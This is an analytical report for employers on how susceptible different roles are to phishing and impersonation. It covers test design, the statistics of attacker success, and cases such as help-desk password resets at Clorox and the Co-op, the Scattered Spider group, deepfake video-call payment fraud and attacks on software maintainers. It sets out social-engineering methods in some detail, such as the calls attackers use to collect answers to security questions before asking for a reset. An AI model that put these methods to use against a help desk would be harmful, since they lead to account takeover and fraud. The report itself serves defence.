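Many employers assume that IT staff are safer because they know more about phishing. The evidence mostly suggests that they are about average.

F-Secure had figures for IT and for DevOps, the teams that build and run software, at two of the four organizations it studied. At the first, 24 percent of IT staff and 26 percent of DevOps staff clicked, compared with 25 percent for the whole organization. At the second, the figures were 21 and 30 percent, compared with 11 percent. Technical staff did not make up for this by reporting more. According to Help Net Security, the two groups ranked third and sixth of nine departments for reporting at the first organization, and twelfth and fifteenth of 17 at the second. F-Secure sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that nobody is safe, but the American university's results are similar. IT and information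 security staff at the university clicked slightly more than average and submitted data almost exactly as often as everyone else.

Some evidence does suggest that IT staff are less susceptible. At the hospital, the administration and IT group had the lowest submission rate in both rounds, though it is unclear how much of that was due to IT. Braun and colleagues also cite a study at a bank in Thailand in which technology departments behaved more securely than departments that deal mainly with people.

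The click rates by role in Pavlica's master's thesis, *Human-Centered Phishing Detection* (2025), should be ignored. The rates are 21 percent for IT staff and 48 percent for non-IT staff, but Pavlica describes them as the product of "role-sensitive probability modeling" that reflects an expectation that IT staff will be more resilient. Because the rates were adjusted to fit that assumption, they cannot be evidence for it. The IT group also had only 19 people, four of whom clicked, and the differences between roles were not statistically significant.

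Employers have no good reason to give IT staff a lower susceptibility score than other employees. Knowing how phishing works may help less than people expect when a message fits the day's tasks. IT staff also often hold powerful accounts, so underestimating their susceptibility is riskier than overestimating it.

### What a gap means to an attacker

A difference of a few points between roles can be statistically solid and still make little difference to an attack. Suppose that every recipient in a role has the same probability *p* of submitting a password and that each decides independently. The chance that all *n* recipients resist is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

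1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, the attacker needs *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) emails, rounded up, where *p* is the group's rate. That is 9 emails for the nursing group, at 29.0 percent, and 12 for administration and IT, at 23.3 percent. At the three cents per email that Czybik and colleagues measured, targeting the less susceptible group costs the attacker nine cents more.

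Even doubling the susceptibility rate makes less difference than it seems to. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 42 emails at a rate of 7 percent and 20 at a rate of 14 percent. Software can easily send either number, and most departments in a large company have that many people.

Tolsdorf and colleagues did a similar calculation and arrived at 45 emails for the hospital as a whole. They used a lower probability, 6.5 percent, because they counted only people who would try to log in within the first 12 hours. An attacker who needs a password the same day has to send more emails than one who can wait until everyone has read their mail.

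In practice, recipients' responses are not independent, which usually helps the defender. An unconvincing email tends to fail with everyone, so the attacker needs more attempts than the average rate implies. One employee's report can also get the message removed from other mailboxes, but the defender has to act quickly. By the end of the first minute in F-Secure's tests, more than three times as many people had clicked as had reported the email.

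The gap matters more when an attacker needs to fool any one member of a small team. If six people can approve a certain kind of payment and the attacker writes to each of them once, the chance of at least one success is 87 percent at a rate of 29.0 percent and 80 percent at a rate of 23.3 percent. But if the less susceptible team had 12 members, the chance would be 96 percent. The number of people who hold a dangerous permission can therefore matter more than how susceptible each of them is.

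An attacker can also write repeatedly to the same person, so a low click rate for a single email gives little protection. In Lain and colleagues' study, participants clicked on 5.7 percent of the test emails, a rate that was low partly because two-thirds of participants saw a warning on them. Even so, 32 percent of participants clicked at least once over the eight tests. If clicks had been independent, that figure would have been 37 percent. It was lower because some people clicked several times while others never did.

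### How an employer can test its own staff

Submission rates in these studies ranged from about 2 percent across the organizations in Braun and colleagues' study to 26 percent at the hospital, so an employer can't assume that any of these rates applies to its own finance team. It can copy the hospital's study design instead. It should first decide on a list of roles, based on what people do and what they can access, and keep roles such as IT and administration separate. It should then write several emails and randomly assign the people in each role to one of them, so that each email reaches the same share of every role.

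Every test email should lead to a form, so that the employer can count submissions as well as clicks. The employer should compare roles on each email separately before averaging the results. A role that does worst on every email is probably more susceptible, but if it does worst on only one, that email probably happened to suit the job.

Randomly assigning emails keeps differences between messages from distorting a comparison of roles. But people aren't randomly assigned to jobs, so a difference between two roles may still come from age or length of service. The cause hardly matters when deciding whom to protect this year, because that decision depends on how the people now in the role behave. Choosing a remedy depends heavily on the cause, so the employer should at least check whether new hires account for the gap.

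The test also has to be large enough. Statisticians usually plan for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that the test would detect a real gap of the expected size four times in five, and would report a gap that doesn't exist only one time in 20. For two groups with rates *p* and *q*, the number of people needed in each is roughly

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

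Distinguishing a 7 percent rate from a 14 percent rate takes about 300 people per group. Distinguishing 23.3 percent from 29.0 percent takes about 930 per group, more than the hospital's entire administration and IT staff. Distinguishing 3 percent from 4 percent, rates as low as the submission rates in Braun and colleagues' study, would take about 5,300 per group. Sending more emails to the same people helps, but less than adding new people, because each person tends to behave consistently.

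Comparing many roles at once can also produce false differences. Nine roles make 36 possible pairs, and at the 5 percent significance level, about two of those pairs would appear to differ even if all nine roles were equally susceptible. An employer should choose the few comparisons it cares about before it sees the results.

Most employers cannot measure most roles separately. They should give each role the company-wide submission rate and adjust it only when a large group's results clearly differ across several test emails. This applies especially to small teams with good results. If none of six help-desk agents submits a password in a test, the team's true rate could still be as high as 39 percent.

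## Adjusting for authority and workload

An employer that gives most roles the company-wide submission rate may suspect that some need a different figure. People who take orders from powerful bosses might be easier to deceive, as might the bosses themselves, staff who are always rushed, and newcomers. The evidence supports modest increases for rushed staff and newcomers. Authority has a large effect, but it depends on who appears to have sent the message. Nearly every employee has a boss whom an attacker could imitate, so authority gives little reason to adjust the rate for particular roles.

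### Messages that appear to come from the boss

Bethany and colleagues tested three stories on the staff of their American university. In one, the recipient's supervisor asked for information about professional development. In another, an email from an events address offered glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse. The third was a job offer from an employee the recipient didn't know. The results below combine the AI-written and human-written versions of each story.

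| Apparent sender and story | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Submitted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, professional development | 3,031 | 61.8% | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| Events address, eclipse eyewear | 3,070 | 38.1% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Unknown colleague, job offer | 3,028 | 51.1% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

Employees were ten times as likely to enter data in response to the supervisor's message as to the stranger's job offer. The supervisor's message did better at every stage. Of the people who opened it, 35 percent clicked, compared with 9 percent for the job offer. Half of those who clicked entered data, compared with 23 percent for the job offer.

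It is impossible to say how much of this was obedience, because the emails differed in topic as well as sender. Supervisors do ask about professional development, but few employees expect a stranger at work to offer them another job. Job offers were also the most common phishing story at the university, and its security team emailed staff a "Scam of the Week" warning, so many recipients may have recognized the trick. A better test would send the same request from the supervisor, a familiar colleague of equal rank and a stranger. Comparing responses to the supervisor and the familiar colleague would show the effect of rank.

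The researchers also asked the 463 people who had entered data why they did so, and 34 replied. On a five-point scale, they agreed most strongly that the internal email address had influenced them (4.77), followed by confidence in the sender's identity (4.51) and the email's relevance (4.35). Urgency came last, at 3.43. Some felt pressure to act quickly because the request seemed to come from their supervisor. Others had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day. These answers suggest that trust and coincidence played a part as well as obedience, but they come from only 7 percent of the people who were deceived, and the researchers did not ask those who resisted the same questions.

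People can also be wrong about what persuaded them. In the German hospital experiment, Tolsdorf and colleagues varied the sender's address independently of the story. An internal address raised submissions by only 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. They suspect that recipients read the part before the @ sign and ignore the rest. A formal closing with the hospital's real contact details raised submissions by 2.9 points overall, though the effect was clear only among the "other" staff, at 7.4 points. Both features relied on the institution's authority, not that of the recipient's own boss, so the small effects don't contradict the university's result.

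A larger study does support it. *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018) rated the emails from nine spear phishing tests, which had gone to 62,000 employees over six weeks, for signs of authority and urgency. Employees were more likely to click when an email contained authority cues. With so many employees, the click rate for each email is very precise, but there were only nine emails. If the ones that invoked authority also happened to have more convincing stories, adding recipients would not reveal it.

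Employers can be fairly confident that a boss's name makes a deceptive message more effective, but the tenfold increase is much less certain. The 10.9 percent rate also comes from test emails that bypassed the university's filters and imitated messages from a compromised internal account. An outsider's email would have to get past those filters, and the university would label it as external.

This has little influence on how roles compare. Almost everyone has a supervisor, so the employer should assume a higher rate for this kind of attack in every role. The effect is most dangerous in jobs where a message from the boss is enough to trigger a payment or a change to someone's account.

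### Whether senior people are easier to deceive

Bethany and colleagues give separate results for the 1,386 employees who supervised at least one person. Subtracting these results from the totals gives the results for everyone else.

| Story | Submissions, supervisors | Submissions, other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, professional development | 6.5% (32 of 490) | 11.7% (297 of 2,541) |
| Events address, eclipse eyewear | 6.0% (27 of 452) | 2.9% (75 of 2,618) |
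| Unknown colleague, job offer | 0.2% (1 of 444) | 1.2% (31 of 2,584) |
| All | 4.3% (60 of 1,386) | 5.2% (403 of 7,743) |

Supervisors were less likely than other employees to submit data in response to a message that appeared to come from their own boss, but more likely to do so in response to the eclipse offer. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance, but the overall difference in submission rates is not. That overall difference also disappears without the student workers, who had the highest submission rate of any role. Assuming that no student workers were supervisors, the remaining non-supervisors submitted data in response to 4.1 percent of the emails. Supervisors opened 66 percent of the emails and other employees opened 48 percent, but the two groups were about equally likely to submit data.

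Someone who supervises one assistant is usually not an executive. The university's administration and leadership staff did no better or worse than the workforce as a whole, but that category includes people of very different rank. None of these results are reported separately for the few most senior people.

Öner and colleagues included job level in their two-year study of a European financial organization and highlighted that senior staff often fail to report phishing emails. This isn't evidence of susceptibility, since a director who deletes a suspicious message has resisted it. But if nobody reports the message, the security team can't remove it from other mailboxes, so poor reporting by senior staff is a reason to expect slower detection and more damage.

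Senior people's reputation for vulnerability may come from how often attackers target or impersonate them. The Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre, an Australian government body, lists senior managers and their staff among the possible targets of social engineering, and also mentions that attackers impersonate senior managers. Targeting raises the exposure of the managers and their assistants, while impersonation raises the exposure of everyone who takes instructions from them. An employer cannot infer from either how likely a manager is to comply with a deceptive request.

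Incident records can cause the same confusion. Bethany and colleagues describe a real attack on high-ranking people at the university. The attacker wanted passwords and hoped to divert payments to an overseas account. The attack affected seven accounts, and dealing with it took more than 2,000 hours of staff time and cost an estimated $73,500. The number of victims isn't enough to estimate how susceptible senior staff are, because you would also have to know how many of them received the message and ignored it.

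Seniority matters once an attacker controls the account. The university's security team noticed that attackers who took over a supervisor's account tended to write to that person's direct reports next. If each of six direct reports has a 10.9 percent chance of submitting a password, and they decide independently, the attacker has about a 50 percent chance of getting at least one more account. An employer should include this risk in the supervisor's consequence score, not the susceptibility estimate.

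### Time pressure

The best-known evidence on workload comes from two American hospital networks. *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020) compared 397 employees' survey answers with how they had behaved in a phishing test about six weeks earlier. The hospitals sent one survey link to people who had clicked the phishing link and another to people who had not, so the researchers could match answers to behavior without knowing anyone's identity.

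Workload predicted clicking (standardized coefficient 0.16, where zero means no relationship), but the intention to follow security policy did not (−0.03). This doesn't show that good intentions make no difference, because the average answer to the question about intention was 6.69 out of 7. Nearly everyone answered the same way, so the answers couldn't be used to distinguish the people who clicked from those who did not.

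The workload effect was modest, and all the factors in the model together explained 4.4 percent of the variation in clicking. Employees whose workload scores were one standard deviation higher, or about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, were roughly 8 percentage points more likely to have clicked. That figure doesn't transfer directly to a normal workforce, because the hospitals had sent the survey to twice as many clickers as non-clickers. The busier employees' odds of clicking were about 1.4 times as high, which would raise a click rate of 10 percent to about 13 percent.

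Jalali and colleagues measured workload by asking people how often they felt rushed or pressured and whether the amount of work interfered with its quality. People who remembered clicking may have been more likely to report these problems. Only 12.8 percent of the people surveyed were included in the analysis, and the busiest employees may have been the least likely to reply. The survey also asked how many emails people received each day, which is closer to an objective measure of workload. The number of emails had no significant relationship with clicking, so an employer can't assume that receiving many emails makes a role more susceptible.

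Wright, Johnson and Kitchens sent phishing tests to employees in the finance division of a large university during their normal work. The study covered 133 employees in 15 workgroups, according to a summary by Hydari and colleagues. Time pressure made people more susceptible, and a central place in the network of working relationships made them less so.

Interviewed for *Study*, a University of Virginia news article (Ramspacher, 2023), Johnson described someone trying to get through 30 emails before a meeting without stopping to ask whether each request is legitimate. An isolated employee may also have nobody convenient to ask. Considering isolation is useful when judging roles, since some jobs involve little contact with colleagues, however busy they are. Night-shift workers and remote contractors might be examples, although the study did not test either.

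The researchers were surprised that the heaviest users of the IT help desk were the most vulnerable. Wright told Ramspacher that these employees may see security as the IT department's responsibility and expect it to rescue them. A simpler possibility is that people who struggle with computers call the help desk more often and find phishing harder to recognize. Either way, employees who call often may need more help than their frequent contact with IT suggests.

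These studies make a link between pressure and susceptibility credible, but they don't show that pressure is the cause, because workloads weren't assigned at random. Rushed employees may differ in experience, or they may be rushed because their team is short-staffed, which also leaves them nobody to check with. If time pressure depends on a team's responsibilities, the finance study is also closer to a comparison of 15 teams than of 133 people.

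Hydari and colleagues followed 19,341 university employees through 17 phishing tests between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked in one test, 20 percent also clicked in the next, compared with 9 percent of those who had not clicked. The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, though their estimates of the part caused by the earlier click range from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. These differences could still come from work, because some jobs are permanently hectic, but a rush that ends after a few days is probably not the main explanation.

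Laboratory evidence is also mixed. Hydari and colleagues cite 2026 research in which multitasking and heavy memory load severely impaired people's ability to detect phishing, whereas the easy memory task in Gohsen and colleagues' experiment generally made no difference to spotting cloned voices. Lack of time can also discourage employees from following correct security practices, according to *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity. A payments clerk might notice that a request is odd but still skip the call-back check because the queue is long, which an email test would not detect.

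An employer could get better evidence from its own staff by sending test emails on random dates and comparing each team's results in busy and quiet weeks. Because the comparison covers the same people in both, lasting differences between them would largely cancel out. The employer should use overtime or backlog records to define a busy week before looking at the test results.

### When the message arrives

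The hospital experiment came close to this. Tolsdorf and colleagues randomly assigned emails to arrive on a Monday or a Friday, in the morning or the afternoon. They also gave some emails urgent wording. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the submission rate, with asterisks marking statistically significant effects.

| Staff group | Morning, compared with afternoon | Friday, compared with Monday | Urgent wording, compared with none |
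|---|---|---|---|
| Medical service | +13.5* | −0.2 | +7.8* |
| Nursing and functional services | +0.9 | +6.0* | +0.5 |
| Administration and IT | +2.4 | +3.7 | +3.6 |
| Other staff | +10.3* | +0.4 | +4.4 |
| All | +5.6* | +2.7* | +2.9* |

The average submission rate among medical staff was 25.8 percent, which implies about 33 percent in the morning and 19 percent in the afternoon, given the 13.5-point gap between them. Nursing staff stayed close to 29 percent all day. An employer would therefore find doctors more susceptible than nurses if it tested only in the morning, but much less susceptible if it tested only in the afternoon.

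Random assignment supports the conclusion that morning delivery caused the extra submissions. It doesn't show that workload was the reason, because the researchers never measured how busy anyone was. Medical staff might read more of the email that arrives in the morning. The estimates also come from only 12 emails, each with a different combination of ten features, and assume that the features don't change one another's effects much.

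Nurses may not read a message soon after it arrives, because they work mainly at the bedside, often share computers, and check email less often than doctors do. Across the whole hospital, submissions rose again on the next working day, about 24 hours after a Monday email and 72 hours after a Friday one. Many people must have acted on the message on a different day from the one the researchers had chosen.

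An attacker can send an email whenever it works best, so the employer shouldn't lower its estimate for doctors just because they are more careful after lunch. The employer should spread its tests across the day and week, in the same proportions for every role. Otherwise it may mistake a difference in timing for a difference between roles.

### New starters and long-serving staff

The case for a higher estimate is stronger for new employees than for senior ones. In the analysis of onboarding at 237 organizations, people in their first 90 days were about 1.4 times as susceptible as everyone else. They may not yet know which requests are normal, how their manager writes, or whom to ask. This explanation would fit the finance study's finding about isolated employees, but neither study tested it.

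Susceptibility may not keep falling with experience. *MORPHEUS* cites evidence that employees with 12 or more years at a company are more susceptible than those with 3 to 11 years. Long-serving employees could have become complacent, but they are also likely to be older, and Öner and colleagues found that older employees were more susceptible in a model that included length of service. Until researchers separate the effects of age and length of service more convincingly, employers have little reason to raise their estimates of susceptibility for long-serving staff.

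The review also cites one study in which less experienced employees were less likely to report phishing, and another in which adjuncts (usually part-time or temporary university teachers) were more susceptible than full-time workers. Both results fit the idea that people with weaker ties to an organization need more help, but the evidence on temporary and contract staff is too limited to support a numerical estimate.

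Being new is a property of the person, and it passes with time. A role needs a permanently higher estimate if it replaces half its staff every year, but only temporary extra care if it has just hired one person. In a small team with a dangerous permission, though, that person may be an attacker's easiest way in.

### Changing a role's estimate

These adjustments are for roles that still have the company-wide rate. Reliable test results for a role already reflect workload and inexperience, so adjusting for them again would count them twice.

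| Condition | Adjustment | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| The request appears to come from the recipient's boss | Use a higher rate for this attack in every role | Direction fairly certain; the size comes mainly from one university |
| The role is senior | None | Overall rates are similar, but there is little evidence on top executives |
| The role is under sustained time pressure | Raise by up to a third | Direction plausible; the size is a rough conversion from self-reports |
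| The role receives a lot of email | None for susceptibility; count it as exposure | One survey found no clear effect |
| The person is in the first 90 days | Raise by up to half | Direction fairly credible; the size comes from one analysis |
| The person works with little contact with colleagues | Raise slightly, or use only to break a tie | One small study |
| The person has served 12 years or more | None | Hard to separate from age |
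| The message arrives at a particular time | None | Effects differ sharply by staff group, and the attacker picks the time |

Adjusting for time pressure takes the most judgment. The evidence concerns how rushed people feel, which they can easily exaggerate when a higher score might bring extra staff. An employer can ask for anonymous answers and raise the estimate only where overtime or backlog records support those answers and the pressure lasts more than a few days.

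Suppose the company-wide submission rate is 5 percent. The estimate would then be between 5 and 6.7 percent for an accounts team that has been overstretched for months, and between 5 and 7.5 percent for a new starter in a calmer team. For a new starter in the overstretched team, the employer should apply only the larger adjustment, because no one has tested whether the two effects add together. If two roles swap ranks depending on where one of them falls within its range, the employer should treat them as equally susceptible and rank them by exposure and consequence.

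## Finding the roles whose access does the most damage

Time pressure and inexperience make people in a role at most 50% more likely to be fooled, but the damage that follows varies far more from role to role. The cleaning-products company Clorox blames $380 million in losses on a few phone calls to its help desk.

An employer can find the roles with the most dangerous access by listing harmful actions and identifying who can perform each one. Starting from job titles would miss contractors and people with leftover permissions.

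1. List the actions that would hurt most in an attacker's hands. Resetting a login, paying a new bank account, publishing software and exporting data belong on most lists. An AI developer would add copying its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
2. For each action, find everyone who can perform or approve it. Use the permission settings in the software, and include contractors, suppliers and deputies.
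3. Add everyone who can take over those people's accounts, for instance by resetting a password or registering a new phone. Repeat until no new names appear.
4. Record what each person must check before acting, and whether the software enforces the check or only a written rule requires it.
5. Count how many people an attacker would have to deceive to complete the action.

Tracing who can take over an account often adds the most names to the list of people with high-risk access. Suppose four finance employees can release large payments, two system administrators can change those employees' permissions, and 12 contract help-desk agents can reset anyone's password. An attacker could get to the money by deceiving any of these 18 people, although the payment software lists only the four finance employees.

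The same tracing can show that two-person approval is weaker than it looks. If a payment needs approval from two of the four finance employees, an attacker can get both approvals by deceiving one agent into resetting both employees' logins.

| Action | People an employer would list first | People it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a login | Help desk, administrators of the login system | Outsourced night shift; employees who can register a new phone for themselves |
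| Paying a new account | Payments staff and their approvers | Payroll; staff who edit suppliers' bank details |
| Publishing software | Release engineers | Volunteers who maintain outside components; administrators of the build system |
| Exporting data | Database administrators | Sales and marketing staff whose software has an export button; suppliers whose software connects to the data |

Activity logs are a useful supplement, but they show only who has performed an action. An attacker can still gain a permission from a manager who has never used it.

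### How a password reset gets around a strong login

Help desks are the best place to start, because their agents can give access to other people's accounts. The clearest official description of how criminals exploit this access is *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), a joint advisory from the FBI, CISA, and Canadian, Australian and British agencies. Scattered Spider is a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks.

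A strong login requires a password and proof that the person has a particular device, such as a phone. Members of the group called help desks posing as employees and persuaded agents to reset the password and replace the employee's registered device with one the caller controlled. The caller could then log in as the employee. Even a hardware key, which uses no code that could be stolen, gives little protection if an agent can replace it over the phone.

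According to the FBI and CISA, the callers look up people's roles online, call to learn what a reset requires, and make further calls to collect the answers before they ask for the reset. An agent who handles one of the early calls may see nothing wrong with it, so an employer that counts only fraudulent reset requests will underestimate the help desk's exposure.

One reset can open many systems, because large companies often let employees use a single login for email, documents and customer records. Once inside, the group looks for stored passwords, backups and source code. Its members also search workplace chat and email for signs that someone has noticed them, and often join the company's calls about the intrusion. A reassuring message in the company's own chat tool is therefore weak evidence during an attack.

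### Checks that agents skipped and checks that callers passed

The Clorox case has the most detailed public record, though much of it is one side's account. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes Clorox's complaint against Cognizant, the contractor that had run its help desk for over a decade.

On August 11, 2023, a caller asked for a new password for an employee's Okta account, which controls access to other services. Clorox alleges that the agent reset that password and the one for remote access without asking who was calling. The agent also reset the second login check. In further calls that day, the caller got more resets and had the agent change the phone number that received login codes. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes an agent in one of the transcripts: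 "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?"

The attacker used the first account to identify an employee in IT security, then called the same help desk twice to take over that person's account, which had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It claims $380 million, of which $49 million went to repairs and most of the rest was lost business. Insurers have paid it $100 million.

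Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it "reasonably performed", and that Clorox's own security was inept. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue. The ruling did not decide whose account is right.

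The attacker might have succeeded even if the agents had followed Clorox's rules. Agents were supposed to use an identity-checking tool, but if it was unavailable, they could ask for the employee's username and manager's name instead. A caller who had done some research could probably have supplied both.

The House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records a similar attack on the Co-op, a British retailer, in April 2025. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's head of technology, told MPs that the attackers impersonated a colleague and answered several security questions correctly to get the account reset. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign by SCATTERED SPIDER* reports that attackers answered correctly in almost all the 2025 incidents it describes. Better discipline might have stopped the Clorox calls, but an agent who asks every required question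 can still let in a caller who knows the answers.

The Co-op's attackers began misusing the account about an hour after the reset. The company's systems raised an alarm within minutes, and it stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. The Co-op had to rebuild about 40 key pieces of equipment and restored service after around 14 days. It later reported £206 million in lost sales.

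Marks & Spencer (M&S), another British retailer, lost more. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation", that a third party was involved, and that the company expected to lose £300 million in profit before insurance. He did not say what job the deceived person held, so the case is weaker evidence about help desks than the Co-op's.

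Norman pointed out that 50,000 people work on M&S's systems and an attacker has to get lucky with only one of them. That is a good reason to assume attackers will sometimes get in. The damage they can do depends on whose login they get, since someone with a shop assistant's login normally can't reset an administrator's.

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Thalha Jubair, a British member of Scattered Spider, and others carried out at least 120 intrusions and collected at least $115 million in ransoms. In nearly all the attacks described in the complaint, according to The Record, the attackers called a help desk, got a password reset, and took over an administrator's account. The alleged victims include the federal courts, whose help desk Jubair is said to have tricked in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

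Two of the ransoms, $25 million and $36.2 million, make up more than half of the alleged total, so an average loss would be a poor guide to how much damage a reset can do. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Jubair pleaded guilty in Britain in June 2026 over an attack on Transport for London. That plea doesn't cover the American charges.

None of these accounts documents the use of AI in the calls. A cloned voice would often be unnecessary, because a contractor who serves thousands of employees rarely knows what any of them sounds like. Jurgen Kutscher, a vice president at the security company Mandiant, told CyberScoop that voice attacks take time and require skill at impersonation, especially against help desks. AI software that researches employees and holds a fluent conversation could reduce the time and skill needed, but this is a forecast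 that these breaches don't confirm.

### Helping callers and checking them

In *Voice phishing skyrockets as smooth crims talk their way in*, Kutscher says that a help desk "by default, tries to help". The impostor and the real employee tell the same story about a lost phone or forgotten password. The real employee may also fail a strict check, because the code would go to the missing phone.

Agents also learn from experience to trust callers. Suppose a help desk handles 10,000 reset requests a year and five are fraudulent. An agent who approves everything is right 99.95 percent of the time and may never hear about the mistakes, while each refusal of a real employee can bring a complaint. The incentive to approve requests is even stronger if a contractor's pay depends on closing calls quickly, because the client suffers most of the damage from a bad reset.

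A stricter check can be worthwhile even if it is expensive. If it adds five minutes to each of those 10,000 calls, agents and callers together lose about 1,700 hours a year, or $83,000 at $50 an hour. The check would pay for itself by preventing a $1 million loss once every 12 years. If a breach led to repairs on the scale that Clorox reports, preventing one in almost 600 years would cover the cost.

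That calculation wrongly treats all delays as equally harmless. A doctor who needs a patient's record at night may not be able to wait five minutes, but an administrator who wants a new phone registered usually can, so an employer doesn't have to accept the same compromise for every account.

### The same methods in 2026

Attackers have continued to exploit help desks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned in May that attackers in several recent incidents had persuaded support staff to reset the second login check or register the attackers' devices. It did not name victims or report losses.

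Other callers pose as IT staff and target employees directly. In January 2026, criminals told employees that their company was updating its login settings. They collected the employees' passwords and codes on fake pages and then registered their own devices on the accounts, according to researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks*. If employees can register a new device without anyone else's approval, any of them can be tricked into giving away their account, however careful the help desk is.

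The attacker's gain then depends on what the account can reach. In October 2026, the fashion retailer Asos said someone had obtained an employee's login by impersonating a trusted contact (Claims Journal, *Hackers Tricked Asos Employee to Steal Work Account Login*, 2026). The attackers used the login to enter outside platforms that held customers' names and contact details. Asos said the attackers did not get payment card details or account passwords.

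ReliaQuest, a security company, reported a better outcome that August. It said an attacker obtained an employee's login but could not open any business applications, because the company allowed access only from devices it already trusted. The attackers disputed this and published screenshots that appear to show the employee's login account, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack*. Both accounts could be partly true, since the attackers may have seen a menu of applications without being able to open them.

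An employer with a similar device rule should score the damage the role's access could do as if the rule had failed, and account for the rule separately. Otherwise the role will look harmless, and the employer may not notice when somebody adds an exception to the rule.

### Staff who release payments

An attacker who can persuade an employee to send money doesn't need to take over an account. The best-known case involving AI happened in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee received a message, apparently from the company's finance chief, about a confidential transaction. Hong Kong police said the employee was suspicious at first but was reassured by a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all fakes. The employee sent HK$200 million, or about $25 million, in 15 transfers to five bank accounts.

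The employee tried to check the request, but used a call that the fraudsters had arranged. A call-back check, which uses contact details already on file, would probably have reached the real finance chief. Police documented the use of AI, but believed that the fraudsters had made the fakes beforehand from public recordings, so the case doesn't show that a live fake could answer an employee's questions convincingly.

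A finance director in Singapore fell for a similar video call in March 2025 and sent about $499,000. Singapore's police said the fake executives on the call were created with AI. As at Arup, the fraudsters set up the call that seemed to confirm the request. The director became suspicious when they asked for another $1.4 million, soon enough for police in Singapore and Hong Kong to recover the first payment.

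Most payment fraud is less elaborate. In 2024, the FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals use email to divert payments. Reported losses were $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. A false invoice doesn't require AI, so an employer shouldn't assume that AI played a part in a fraud unless investigators have found evidence of it.

The access list should also include people who can change supplier bank details, even if they never release a payment. If an attacker tricks a clerk into changing a supplier's details, the next routine payment goes to the attacker. The approver sees a real supplier and a real invoice for the right amount, so even two-person approval of the payment may not catch the change.

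### Developers and maintainers

Software developers can be valuable targets because other people's computers may automatically install what they publish. Their machines also often store keys to other systems. Attackers have posed as recruiters, collaborators and support staff to approach them.

In 2022, thieves stole about $620 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin Network, a payment system run by the game company Sky Mavis. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers. According to the news site The Block, the hackers had sent a senior engineer a fake job offer in a document containing spyware.

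Moving the money required five of nine approval keys, so it appeared to need several independent decisions. But Sky Mavis held four of the keys and could still sign for an outside organization that had given it temporary permission months earlier and never withdrawn it. Deceiving one engineer gave the attackers a route to all five. An employer could have found this weakness by tracing who controlled each approval, but not by counting approvers.

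An attacker can also spend years posing as a collaborator. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to XZ Utils, a free compression tool found in many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to accept more help. On the strength of Jia Tan's good work, the project made them a co-maintainer with the power to publish releases, without knowing who they were. Jia Tan then hid a back door in versions released in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it while investigating slow logins, before most systems had installed those versions.

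The attack on npm, a widely used library of JavaScript software, was much quicker. In September 2025, an email posing as npm support tricked a maintainer into giving away his login, including his two-factor code. The attackers then published altered versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Other developers noticed within hours, and the attackers seem to have made very little money. But they could have done huge damage, and an employer should base the consequence score on that potential damage rather than on the amount stolen.

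No public evidence shows that attackers used AI to deceive the developers in these cases, but AI has helped attackers after a break-in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes malware that used an AI tool already on the victim's computer to find keys for npm and GitHub, a service where developers store code. A developer's computer may therefore give an attacker faster access to more systems than the developer's job title suggests.

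In November 2026, the password manager company 1Password confirmed that an attacker had taken source code through an employee's GitHub account (Jones, 2026, *1Password says hacker breached employee GitHub account and stole limited customer data*). The company said its customers' stored passwords were safe. The breach shows what a developer's account can expose, but it is not evidence of social engineering unless the company says how the attacker got in.

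### System administrators

System administrators can change other people's access, turn off security tools and delete backups. Those who run the login system, the backups or the software that hosts many servers on one machine deserve particular attention. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now attack all three systems so that victims can't recover without paying. An attacker who encrypts the storage that holds the hosted servers can disable all of them at once.

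In the Clorox complaint and the American prosecution, the attackers got access to powerful accounts by deceiving the help desk. The account holders may have done nothing wrong. The check on the reset failed, so the administrator's consequence score also has to apply to everyone who can reset that account.

Administrators can also be deceived themselves. An FBI and CISA advisory describes callers who pose as IT staff and ask employees to install remote-control software, and an administrator who agreed could hand over much of the network. But the advisory's account of those calls doesn't document any use of AI, and neither do the reports on Clorox and the American charges.

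### Assistants who act for executives

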